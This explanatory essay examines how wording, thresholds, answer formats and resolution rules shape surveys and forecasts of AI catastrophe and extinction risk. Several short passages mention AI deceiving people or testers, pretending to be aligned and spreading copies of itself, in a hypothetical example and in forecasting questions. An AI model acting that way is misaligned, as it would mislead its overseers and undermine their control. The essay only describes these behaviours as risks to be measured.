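Alongside the tournament, the institute surveyed 912 college graduates, largely from Britain and the United States. When it asked for percentages, their median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% from any cause and 2% from AI. In a follow-up survey, it showed people from the same sample ten probabilities for comparison, including a 1 in 2 chance of a coin landing tails, a 1 in 300,000 chance of dying from lightning and a 1 in 10 million chance that a random newborn will become US president. It then asked them to fill in the X in "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction from AI.

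The two figures for AI differ by a factor of 600,000. In a world of eight billion people, a 2% chance of extinction means 160 million expected deaths, and a 1 in 30 million chance means about 270. A government could justify almost any precaution with the first figure and almost none with the second.

The follow-up changed both the answer format and the examples, so we don't know how much each contributed. People may associate percentages with ordinary uncertainties such as elections, and "1 in X" with lotteries. The examples may also have led people to give values of X closer to the millions. To separate these effects, researchers could show one group the same rare events as percentages, and show another group common events, such as rolling a five, before asking for "1 in X". Some people may also have misunderstood the format. Anyone who thinks 1 in 700 is more than 1 in 500 would write a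 larger X to express greater worry.

Neither answer is obviously right. In *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, the institute explains that people usually treat very unlikely events as impossible, but give them too much weight when asked about them. Ezra Karger, its research director, said in a podcast interview (*#200*, Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains". He thought the tournament's estimates of extinction could be too high or too low.

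The post *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel”* cites the experiment as evidence that a question's wording can bias answers enormously. A researcher who worked on the panel's report replied that the experiment shows a problem with measuring low probabilities rather than the general effect of wording. If he is right, the experiment is a poor guide to how people answer questions about more likely events.

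But the people in the survey had started with a median of 5% for extinction from any cause, which isn't tiny and is within the range that AI researchers and executives quote in public. Their answers may have been so easy to move because most of them had never thought about the question before. One of the institute's employees expected a smaller effect among experts, who mostly had settled views, and among superforecasters, who are used to converting between formats. That is plausible, but even a much smaller effect would be important. A thousandfold drop would turn the superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction from AI into about 1 in 260,000.

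For credences this small, it would help to ask the question in both formats and show people what each answer implies. An answer of 2% implies that extinction from AI by 2100 is about 6,000 times as likely as the respondent's own death by lightning, while 1 in 30 million implies that it is a hundredth as likely. If a respondent finds both implications absurd, her credence is probably somewhere in between, and comparisons with other events could narrow it down.

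## Surveys of AI experts and the effect of the definition

AI researchers are more used to numbers than the public is, but their answers also depend on the wording of the question. In autumn 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had recently published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). The survey was the third in a series that began in 2016. Each participant answered one of three randomly assigned questions about the chance of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

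| Cause named in the question | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 16.2% | 5% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 19.4% | 10% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 14.4% | 5% |

AI advances could lead to extinction in ways other than loss of control, such as a war fought with weapons that AI helped to design. The probability of extinction through loss of control therefore shouldn't be higher than the probability of extinction from AI advances in general, yet its median is twice as high. The survey randomly assigned more than 600 people to each group, so the difference in wording probably caused the gap. Naming a particular danger may have made it easier to imagine. The 2022 survey produced the same two medians.

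The medians exaggerate the effect, though. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the median stays at 5% until half of them say 10% or more, and then it jumps to 10%. The share who said 10% or more varied only from 41% to 51% across the three questions.

A similar jump occurred in the next round of the series, which the research group AI Impacts carried out in December 2024 and published in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the median answer to the first question doubled from 5% to 10%, but the mean rose only to 18.3%. The mean is higher than the median because a minority of participants gave large probabilities (26% answered 25% or more). A journalist could truthfully report the newer result as either 10% or 18%.

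The question covers permanent disempowerment as well as extinction, so neither number is a probability of extinction alone. Participants might include a future in which AI rules the world and most people survive, depending on how they understand "severe".

### Every task and every job

In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues asked some participants when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and asked others the same question about every occupation. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations. This 69-year gap is strange because occupations are made up of tasks, so machines that could do every task should be able to do every occupation.

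Grace and colleagues don't know what caused the 69-year gap. They told only the first group to assume that nothing would seriously disrupt science, and they first asked the second group about four jobs, including surgeon and truck driver. Some respondents may also have given the date when employers would actually replace their workers, although the question was only about when this would be feasible.

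The answer format also affected the forecasts. On the question about tasks, participants who had to name the year when the chance would reach 50% put it 17 years away. Others gave probabilities for fixed years, and their answers implied that it was 34 years away.

In the 2024 round, the two dates were 2042 and 2098, and Portfolio reports that the reason for the gap is still unclear. A government that expects full automation in 2042 has to plan for people who already have jobs, whereas most of the people it would plan for in 2098 haven't been born.

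### Sceptics who expect trouble later

The outcome in the question also affects how far groups of forecasters disagree. The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives their median probabilities for disasters from any cause by 2100. Experts gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe, defined as the death of about a tenth of humanity, which was about twice the superforecasters' 9%. For extinction, the experts' 6% was six times the superforecasters' 1%. For extinction caused by AI, the experts' 3% was about eight times the superforecasters' 0.38%.

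The two groups might have disagreed mainly about whether powerful AI would arrive at all. After the tournament, some participants estimated the chance of extinction by 2100 on the assumption that AI could fully replace human labour by 2070. The superforecasters' median rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%. The experts' figure was still six times as high, down from nine times, so most of the disagreement was about what such AI would do. (The comparison is imperfect, because the second question didn't require AI to be the cause.)

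In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with 22 people, chosen because they disagreed. Eleven were sceptics, including nine superforecasters, and eleven were experts worried about AI. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31. The institute reports that the sceptics' estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the worried group's estimate fell from 25% to 20%. Lohn used the initial figures to argue that the two groups could share a Belief.

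The question defined existential catastrophe strictly, as either extinction or a collapse that left fewer than a million people, or a tiny world economy, for at least a million years. The institute also asked a broader question, about the chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low self-reported well-being within the next thousand years. The sceptics put this at 30%, which was 250 times their estimate for existential catastrophe, while the worried group put it at 40%, only twice their earlier estimate.

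The institute changed both the outcome and the deadline, so we can't tell how much each contributed, but the deadline clearly mattered. Both groups thought AI would probably outperform people at almost all economically useful mental work by 2100. But the worried group's median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Someone who heard only the 0.12% might conclude that the sceptics thought AI was harmless.

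### Fifty deaths or 800 million

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. It offers a cleaner test of the definition's effect because the same panel answered questions about two very different thresholds. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes the ninth wave of questions, from May and June 2026.

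The lower threshold was an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave this a 62% chance of happening by the end of 2050. The higher threshold was an AI-related catastrophe in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. The panel considered that question under slow progress, where AI in 2030 is still only a capable assistant, and under rapid progress, where it matches or beats the best people at both mental and physical work. The table gives the median expert's answers.

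| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

For 2050, the higher threshold lowers the experts' median from 62% to between 1% and 5%. The assumed speed of progress makes a further difference, which the institute describes as roughly fivefold. That is right for 2050 and 2100, but the difference for 2030 is more than twelvefold.

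At the lower threshold, the answer depends much less on who gives it. The median superforecaster gave 70% and the median member of the public gave 35%. The superforecasters were more pessimistic than the experts here, but those in the 2022 tournament were far less worried than the experts about extinction. If the two groups of superforecasters think alike, they expect AI to cause disasters but doubt that any will be big enough to threaten humanity.

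The panel also disagreed about what counts as an AI catastrophe. In the rapid-progress world, the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15%, and attributed about two-thirds of the risk to AI. Those who attributed more argued that AI is becoming so involved in everything that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine. Others treated the main non-AI dangers as separate risks. Two people could expect the same pandemic, in which AI played some part, and disagree about whether to count it as an AI catastrophe.

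### When $100 billion counts as a catastrophe

Another study published in June 2026, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues), seems much more alarming. It surveyed 272 specialists in AI risk in three rounds between September and November 2025. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic.

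The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of reaching the catastrophic level by 2030 if companies and governments take no new precautions. The highest figure was 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities such as deceiving people, developing weapons or spreading copies of itself. They thought cost-effective precautions would reduce that figure to 12% and leave five risks above 10%.

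On the Delphi scale, "catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable damage to something less tangible, such as democracy. A million deaths is about one eight-hundredth of the death toll in the other panel's catastrophe, and a $100 billion loss need not involve any deaths. Treating a million deaths and a $100 billion loss as equivalent implies a value of $100,000 per life. The other panel's lower threshold, of 50 deaths or $100 billion, implies $2 billion per life.

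Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the levels may not match across types of harm. They suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. They first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it after a trial run because some of the risks already cause more damage than that every year. With the lower figure, the chance of catastrophe from those risks would have been almost 100% before anyone answered.

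The change also left a gap in the scale, since a $50 billion loss is now too large for the "severe" level and too small for "catastrophic". A panellist quoted by PPC Land found a similar problem lower on the scale, where "substantial" harm starts at $1 million. If AI puts 200 graphic designers who each earn $50,000 out of work for a year, the loss is $10 million, ten times that threshold.

The University of Queensland (2026), where some of the researchers work, announced the result as at least a 10% chance of a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or a global collapse of democracy and civil rights. That is accurate, but a reader who remembers only the first item will think the experts gave a 10% chance of a million deaths, which they didn't estimate separately. Saeri and colleagues say that some experts may have concentrated on whichever harm was easiest to quantify, such as financial losses.

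The experts didn't estimate the chance of at least one catastrophe, and we can't calculate it from the 18 risks because one disaster could belong to several categories. The chance would be about 85% if the risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance (1 − 0.9^18 ≈ 0.85).

### Separating the threshold from the people

The table compares these estimates. The figures are medians, except for the AI systems' upper limit and the Delphi study's figure, which is a mean.

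| Outcome caused by AI | Deadline | Who answered | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | 2050 | Longitudinal panel's experts | 62% |
| A million deaths, $100 billion in losses or similar, from dangerous capabilities alone | 2030 | Delphi study's experts | 21.5% |
| More than 10% of humanity dies | 2030 | Longitudinal panel's experts | 0.08–1% |
| A tenth of humanity dies | 2030 | AI systems | Under 0.5% |
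| Extinction | 2100 | 2022 tournament's AI experts | 3% |
| Extinction | 2100 | 2022 tournament's superforecasters | 0.38% |
| Extinction or severe disempowerment | None | AI authors, 2024 | 10% |

The last row has a higher probability than several milder-sounding outcomes because it has no deadline and because people can be disempowered without dying.

For 2030, the Delphi study's 21.5% is about 20 times the longitudinal panel's figure for a catastrophe under rapid progress, and about 270 times its figure under slow progress. We can use the longitudinal panel's own answers to estimate how much of this comes from the threshold. Its experts gave a one-in-four chance that a major harm event, if there is one, will happen by 2031. Combining this with their 62% gives

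0.62 × 0.25 ≈ 15.5%

for an event that kills 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage by about 2031. Within this one group, then, moving from the lower threshold to the higher one reduces the probability by a factor of between 15 and 190. Only a factor of 21.5/15.5, or about 1.4, remains between the two groups.

That remainder probably understates how much the groups differ. The longitudinal panel's question was easier to satisfy in some ways, since 50 deaths were enough and any kind of AI-driven event counted. If both groups had the same beliefs, we might expect the panel's figure to be higher than the Delphi figure for a single risk, but it is lower. One possible reason is that the Delphi study also counted damage to rights and democracy. Another is that it reported means, which can be much higher than medians. In the 2023 survey of AI authors, the median was 5% and the mean was 16%.

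The experts may also have been more worried to begin with. Saeri and colleagues warn that experts who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more concerned than those who don't, and that each rated only the risks they specialised in. The threshold explains most of the gap, but we can't work out exactly how much the choice of people explains.

The AI systems in the table are from Tetlock's project, the Automatic AI Risks Outlook. Harford reported their estimates as under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050, which are compatible with the longitudinal panel's ranges of 0.08–1% and 1–5%. Humans and AI systems therefore give broadly similar answers when the threshold is the same.

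Like the agreement among the 241 language models, this is only weak evidence that anyone is right. But AI forecasters could be very useful for studying definitions. Human panellists would get tired and try to keep their answers consistent, whereas researchers could ask the same AI system about hundreds of thresholds, starting afresh each time so that earlier answers don't influence later ones.

### Who answers, and who doesn't

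Surveys of AI researchers usually have low response rates. About 15% of the people Grace and colleagues contacted took part in 2023, and the response rate in 2024 was about 10%. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part after reading the 2023 questions. He told Scientific American (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*) that many of them were written from the perspective of people who already believe in existential risk, and he argued that this promotes that belief.

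AI Impacts' *FAQ* responds to a related criticism, that unworried people quit the survey partway through. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end. Even if everyone who quit had been among the least worried, the median would still have been 5%. These figures don't account for people who never started the survey.

Responsible AI UK's survey *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* suggests that Dietterich has a point about framing. In it, 3% of researchers were concerned about existential risk, though a larger share worried about controlling advanced AI. In the AI Impacts surveys, around half of respondents gave extinction or disempowerment at least a 10% chance. These results don't necessarily conflict, because a researcher may give a 10% chance when asked for a number and still worry mainly about something else.

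Other choices about whom to survey shift the results in different directions. In the 2022 tournament, about 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement in which many people see AI as a threat to humanity's survival, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The AI Impacts surveys probably include too few researchers from the leading AI companies, because these companies publish less than they used to.

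Palisade Research, a non-profit group, released interviews with twelve current and former employees of those companies. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Geoffrey Irving put the chance of human extinction at about 50% and Neel Nanda at 10% or more. But Palisade recruited people through its own contacts, many of the interviewees came from safety teams, and Palisade says the group isn't representative.

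*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November 2026 that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced AI. The result matches a survey in which the news site Cybernews questioned 103 researchers in early October. According to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*, almost 40% of them wanted to slow down and 15.7% wanted a temporary halt. More than four in ten put the probability of an AI catastrophe this century at 10% or higher. Even in a random sample of 103 people, chance alone could shift a result of 40% by almost ten points either way.

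Alliancy begins by saying that nearly two-thirds of the researchers thought a major risk to humanity within five years was plausible. Playtech's fuller account, *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, shows that the question was about AI systems that can improve themselves. Only about a quarter of the researchers thought such systems already existed.

Playtech also reports that 22.3% of the researchers thought artificial general intelligence (AGI) already existed. Cybernews defined AGI as a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. The longitudinal panel's definition is much stricter. It requires AGI to outperform a professional in the top tenth on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The Forecasting Research Institute's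 *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median expert gave 2050 as the date by which most of the panel would agree that AGI exists, if they ever do. The two groups could give these answers even if they held similar views about existing AI.

Experts given the same definition can still disagree. The newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and other experts how likely advanced AI was to cause extinction, or a comparable permanent loss of human control, before 2050. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that three mathematics professors at the same Swedish university said 60–80%, while others said the risk was low. A third group thought too little was known to give an estimate. Surveys that publish only an average of the estimates omit this third view.

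### Whether the experts are right

A well-run survey can show what a group believes about an outcome as the question defines it. Adding participants makes the estimate of that belief more precise, but doesn't make the belief itself more accurate. For example, the Delphi study gives a 95% confidence interval of 16.9–26.4% for catastrophe from dangerous capabilities. The interval describes uncertainty about the experts' average opinion, and the true risk could be far outside it.

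Grace and colleagues point out that participants' answers differ so much that few can be close to the truth. Averaging the answers helps if the errors cancel out, but not if most participants share a bias.

People can check forecasts of AI's abilities much sooner than forecasts of catastrophe. In April and May 2026, the longitudinal panel forecast the length of software tasks that AI would complete with 80% success by the end of the year, measured by how long the tasks take a human expert. The median expert said 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, the testing organisation METR reported that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3.1 hours. If the experts underestimate progress in general, their forecasts for rapid progress deserve more attention than their forecasts for slow progress. But we still wouldn't know whether 1% is the right probability of catastrophe by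 2030 if progress is rapid.

Even after an event, whether a forecast has come true depends on how the event was defined. In the ninth wave, the median expert gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. The institute ruled that this didn't count because the models had already been released.

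## Attempts to make undefined outcomes scorable

The institute's ruling followed from its resolution criteria, the written rules for judging whether a forecast has come true. The criteria covered only first releases, so a forecaster who had correctly expected the US government to step in that month would still have lost. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*, prediction market users call such a person a "rulescuck".

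The narrow wording was meant to separate limits on publishing a model from limits on using it. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert gave a 25% chance of a restricted release by 2028 and 75% by 2034. Panellists who expected one to come late had argued that governments usually regulate how people use a technology rather than its publication, and the June directive fits their view. A looser criterion, such as "a government restricts access to an AI model", would have counted the directive in favour of the panellists who expected early action. But under the narrow wording, anyone who heard only that the event hadn't happened yet might think that governments weren't intervening with AI companies.

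### Writing criteria for "solved"

Forecasters on the website Metaculus have given probabilities for the question *Will the control problem be solved before the creation of "weak" Artificial General Intelligence?* The control problem is how to keep powerful AI under human control, either by aligning it or by other means such as limiting what it can do. In April 2022 the forecasters put the chance at 10%, according to Metaculus' *AI safety and timelines*, an essay written for a Metaculus contest. An undated version of the question's page gives a median of 1% from 212 forecasters.

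Neither figure is the probability that researchers will solve the problem in time. The answer is No if they solve it after the first AGI but before the first superintelligence, even though that might be soon enough. There may also be little time left before the first AGI. In July 2026, the median Metaculus forecast for the arrival of weak AGI was 3 September 2027. Someone who expects weak AGI in 2027, a solution to the control problem in 2029 and superintelligence in 2035 is an optimist, but should still answer close to zero.

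Forecasters can avoid the word "solved" by predicting something they can count. Metaculus has had questions about the number of AI safety papers, which was 560 in the year to January 2022. The essay warns against confusing this number with progress. Some researchers don't publish their work, and future papers may use new terms that the count misses.

AGI is no easier to define. Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money, had a tiny market titled *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* Traders gave a 76% chance that the first system to meet the Metaculus criteria wouldn't be AGI in the opinion of the market's author.

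Manifold's *Will OpenAI's Superalignment project produce a significant breakthrough in alignment research before 2027?* had more detailed criteria. The breakthrough had to be about as important for alignment as the Transformer, the design behind modern language models, was for AI in general. One example was finding the part of GPT-3 that does addition and editing it to introduce specific errors. Another was detecting a language model that only pretends to be aligned and finding out when training produces one, which would be an achievement but could also be alarming news about alignment. Anything else could qualify on an "I know it when I see it" basis.

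The author also promised to resolve the question NO if the team dissolved or reorganised first. The question resolved NO on 17 May, before the deadline, and no other clause allowed an early NO. The result therefore reflects a change at OpenAI and gives almost no evidence about how hard alignment is.

Even experienced question writers can produce loose criteria. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) turned experts' worries into forecasting questions, and their writers considered likely false positives and false negatives before choosing a wording. One expert imagined an AI system doing something bad or deceptive after its release, and an investigation finding that it wasn't a mistake. The finished question can resolve yes in several ways, including if a leading AI company publicly reports "deceptive" behaviour by one of its most advanced systems. A company could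 meet this criterion by reporting that its model lied in a harmless test, while a serious case that a company concealed would not count.

### Naming a judge

If no written rule captures an idea, forecasters can agree to accept the judgment of a person or panel. One of McCaslin and colleagues' questions resolves yes if Joe Carlsmith is at least 90% confident that a certain kind of planning, strategically aware AI exists. Another, about a great advance in alignment, can resolve yes if a panel of alignment researchers agrees that a method has no substantial alignment problems and wouldn't develop any at a larger scale. *AI safety forecasting questions* (2023) mentions a "resolution council" that could resolve questions when no other source can.

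Naming a judge doesn't remove every ambiguity. Traders commenting on Manifold's market *Will Superalignment succeed, according to Eliezer Yudkowsky?* discussed whether the "core technical challenges" were the challenges as Yudkowsky saw them or as OpenAI did. One suggested that if Yudkowsky's view applied, the answer might already be NO, because OpenAI could be working on different ones.

People who forecast a verdict also have to forecast the judge. Suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance that researchers will solve alignment. If the judge would recognise a real solution 90% of the time and wrongly accept a false one 5% of the time, the chance of a yes is

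(0.3 × 0.9) + (0.7 × 0.05) = 30.5%.

If the judge would accept only a fifth of real solutions and no false ones, the chance drops to 6%, even though the forecaster's opinion of alignment hasn't changed.

### Scoring forecasters against one another

A judge's verdict might still be decades away, or might never come if the question is about extinction. Some researchers therefore score forecasters by other people's forecasts. This is a form of intersubjective resolution, which means settling a question by what a group of people say because no external fact settles it. In reciprocal scoring, which Ezra Karger and colleagues proposed in 2021, the steps are:

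1. The organisers divide the forecasters into two groups that can't talk to each other.
2. Each forecaster predicts the other group's median answer, for example on the chance of human extinction by 2100.
3. The organisers compare each prediction with the median that the other group actually gives, and pay more for a closer match.

A forecaster can't see what the other group is doing, but she knows its members have similar evidence and the same incentive. If she expects them to reason carefully, she can best predict their answer by reasoning carefully about the question herself.

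But if she states r and the other group's median is m, her penalty is (r − m)², which doesn't depend on whether humanity survives. If everyone remembers that the last survey's median was 5% and expects everyone else to say 5%, they will all get perfect scores by saying 5%, even if each privately believes 20%.

The method also discourages people from using information that only they have. Suppose an engineer has seen an unreleased AI model deceive its testers and has raised her probability of a catastrophe from 5% to 40%. The other group hasn't heard about the deception, so she gets the best score by saying 5%.

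A self-resolving market applies a similar idea to traders who arrive one at a time. Suppose the price starts at 10%. Ann moves it to 20%, Ben moves it to 25%, and the market then closes at random. Ben's price stands in for the missing outcome. Ann's trade reduced the squared distance to that price from 0.0225 to 0.0025, so she earns 0.02. Ben gets a flat fee because his price can't be scored against itself. The random closing time prevents traders from knowing who will be last.

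If each trader adds information and learns from earlier prices, the closing price can reflect more than any one trader knows. But a trader will also profit if she correctly guesses which false rumour another trader is about to believe.

Manifold's *If humanity avoids AI Doom until 2060, what will have contributed to this?* tries to stop people from trading on one another's opinions. The plan was to close the question after about a week, return everyone's stakes, then restore and settle the bets in 2060. Nobody can profit from a short-term change of opinion, but traders have to wait decades to be paid in play money, and will never be paid if humanity dies out or the website closes.

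### How a share of votes became a probability

In November 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute published the first results of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. The average expert gave a 23% chance of "rapid" progress by 2030 and a 28% chance of "slow" progress. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels good enough for a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks, and outperforms any human software engineer.

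Nobody had asked the experts for those probabilities. As *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel”* pointed out, they had to predict what percentage of panellists would choose each scenario at the end of 2030 as the best match for AI progress. A footnote made matters worse by describing a third question, about the probability that panellists would choose each scenario. The blogger titotal explained how the three differ.

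Take an expert whose credence in rapid progress is 0.23. She thinks that 80% of the panel will choose "rapid" if progress really is rapid, and that 10% will choose it if progress isn't. The expected share of votes is

(0.23 × 0.8) + (0.77 × 0.1) = 0.261, or about 26%.

But in the two futures she imagines, the share is either 80% or, much more likely, 10%, and never 26%.

| What she is asked for | Her answer |
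|---|---|
| The chance that progress is rapid | 23% |
| The chance that "rapid" gets the most votes | 23% |
| The expected share of votes for "rapid" | 26% |
| The most likely share of votes for "rapid" | 10% |

The first two answers match only because she is sure the panel's majority will be right. In Titotal's example, an expert thinks the panel has a 90% chance of picking "rapid" if that is correct and a 20% chance if it isn't. With the same 23% credence that "rapid" is correct, the chance that the panel picks it is 36%.

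The best answer to the institute's actual question depends on the scoring rule. If the penalty is the square of the error, the forecaster should state the expected share, 26%, because her expected penalty is then 0.087, compared with 0.113 for stating 10%. If the penalty is the size of the error, she should state 10%, because her expected penalty is then 0.16, compared with 0.25 for stating 26%. Titotal reports that the institute used squared errors.

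If the average expert really did state an expected share of 23%, we can also calculate their credence in rapid progress. It is (0.23 − b)/(a − b), where a is the share who would choose "rapid" when progress is rapid and b is the share who would choose it otherwise.

| Votes for "rapid" if progress is rapid | Votes for "rapid" if it isn't | Credence in rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 23% |
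| 80% | 10% | 19% |
| 90% | 20% | 4% |
| 60% | 5% | 33% |

The published 23% is therefore compatible with credences from 4% to 33%, depending on what experts expect of the panel. It equals their credence if they expect the panel to be unanimous and correct.

Even that case is confusing. The critic who first raised the problem imagined asking volcanologists what percentage of their colleagues will say, in 2050, that a certain Icelandic volcano has erupted. The percentage will be close to either 0 or 100. The critic thought that a volcanologist who considers an eruption 51% likely should answer 100%. But if answers are scored by squared error, the volcanologist should answer 51%, even though she knows that number will be wrong.

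Few people would do this calculation in the middle of a long survey. The question was three and a half pages long, mostly describing the scenarios, and didn't end with a reminder of what respondents had to predict. David Mathers, a superforecaster who responded, admitted that he had misread it. The institute had already excluded another question, about students' use of AI, because many people had misunderstood it. We don't know how many experts gave a probability, how many gave an expected share and how many gave a most likely share, so we can't calculate their credences from the average.

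The institute defended the design by saying that it could check the panel's accuracy later by counting votes, even if people disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true. Karger, its research director, gave the example of a panellist who will say "rapid" whatever happens but can still usefully forecast his colleagues' votes. Titotal replied that such a forecast combines the panellist's view of AI with his view of the panel, and readers can't separate the two. A forecast of 50% could come from someone who trusts the panel and thinks rapid progress is as likely as not, or from someone who thinks the panellists will answer at random.

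One of the report's authors also defended presenting the answers as probabilities, describing this as an appeal to intersubjective resolution, but agreed that the report should have said "best matching". Panellists had only three scenarios to choose from, so one who saw no progress at all would still have to vote for "slow".

By 2 December the institute had corrected the report. It now says that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will choose the rapid scenario. Karger said the error did not greatly affect the report's five main findings, each of which rested on several pieces of evidence. Titotal accepted this, but noted that only a few of the 18 questions were about AI progress in general and that people often quote single figures from reports.

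The corrected sentence is accurate, but most readers want to know about AI rather than a future vote. Titotal suggested asking experts directly for the probability of rapid progress, even though nobody can score the answer. The institute could then add a question or two about the panel's votes and score those. This would also show how far each expert trusts the panel, which the original survey did not.

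### Building a tree of earlier questions

Another approach is to leave the distant outcome unscored and forecast earlier events that would change people's minds about it. This puts into practice the idea of getting a sceptic and a pessimist to agree on precursors. Between May 2022 and October 2023, McCaslin and colleagues at the institute tested a way to find such events.

Researchers interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Each person first gave a probability that AI would reduce humanity to fewer than 5,000 people by 2100. They then named events, each at least 10% likely, that would change this probability a lot, and gave the new probability if each one happened. Most interviewers asked for events at three successive dates, such as 2030, 2050 and 2070. The result is a conditional tree, in which each event branches into "happens" and "doesn't happen" and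 each path ends in a new probability of extinction.

Staff turned the events into 75 questions with written criteria. One expert worried that AI might lock people out of an important part of life. The resulting question resolves yes if, for example, AI systems in one country freeze the money of at least 1% of the population for a year or stop 5% of adult citizens from voting in a national election.

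The researchers then measured how informative each question was, meaning the share of a forecaster's uncertainty about extinction that she expects the answer to remove. Suppose her credence in extinction is 1%, and a warning sign with a 10% chance of appearing would raise it to 5%. Learning whether the sign appears would remove about 9% of her uncertainty on average. For a sign that would raise her credence to 50% but has only a 0.1% chance of appearing, the figure is about 3%, because the sign will almost certainly not appear.

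Eight superforecasters rated some of the new questions, along with ten popular ones from Metaculus and Manifold. The table gives the average share of uncertainty that each answer would remove.

| Question | Source | Uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills over a million people by 2050 and the world's response is inadequate | Interviews | 6.34% |
| AI locks many people out of banking, voting, travel or similar by 2030 | Interviews | 3.55% |
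| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years until 2030 | Interviews | 1.68% |
| OpenAI's Superalignment project succeeds | Platforms | 0.28% |
| AI passes the Turing test in a well-known bet | Platforms | 0.27% |

Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as those from the platforms, a statistically significant difference. Among questions that resolve later, those from the interviews were eleven times as informative, but that difference was not significant.

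The comparison favoured the new questions because the same eight superforecasters had helped to select most of them from the original 75 in a quick first round, while the researchers had chosen the platform questions for their popularity. With only eight people, a single enthusiastic response could also raise the average a great deal, as happened with the question about AI locking people out. For every question, at least one person expected to learn little or nothing from the answer.

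The superforecasters also disagreed with a group of eleven worried experts about which questions would be informative. The most informative question for the experts was whether there would still be no aligned AGI in 2070. They expected the answer to remove 14.71% of their uncertainty, compared with 0.37% for the superforecasters. The criteria for that question rely partly on a survey asking experts if AI is aligned, so this outcome also depends on somebody's judgment.

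Conditional forecasts are also difficult to make. If a forecaster gives an event a 20% chance, and extinction a 10% chance if that event happens, her overall probability of extinction must be at least 2%. McCaslin and colleagues found that forecasters often broke this rule at first, so the survey software prompted them to revise their answers.

Even good precursors may settle little of the disagreement by 2030. In the institute's 2023 project with sceptical and worried participants, the median pair began 22.7 percentage points apart on the risk of an existential catastrophe. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that learning the answer to one of the best questions resolving by 2030 would be expected to narrow that gap by about 1.2 points.

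These figures measure how much people expect to change their minds, which may differ from how much they will or should. McCaslin and colleagues suggest surveying the participants again once the 2030 questions have resolved. A participant who said a warning sign would raise her credence from 1% to 5%, but who stays at 1% when it appears, would then have to explain why.

### AI systems as question writers and judges

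Building the conditional trees took more than 20 interviews and a team of question writers. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, gave this kind of work to AI agents that can search the web. The agents read 2,500 news articles and company forecasts and wrote 14,073 questions about events in late 2025. Other agents checked the questions for quality and ambiguity, and checked whether an AI system could find the answers. After these checks and the removal of duplicates, 1,499 questions remained, about one in nine.

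In January 2026, three agents using Google's Gemini 3 Pro looked up the answers. They disagreed on 131 questions, and an agent using Anthropic's Opus 4.5 gave a further opinion on those. A human expert then checked 100 randomly chosen questions. The expert found that three had no valid answer and that the AI system had made four mistakes, two of which were giving answers to questions that had no valid one.

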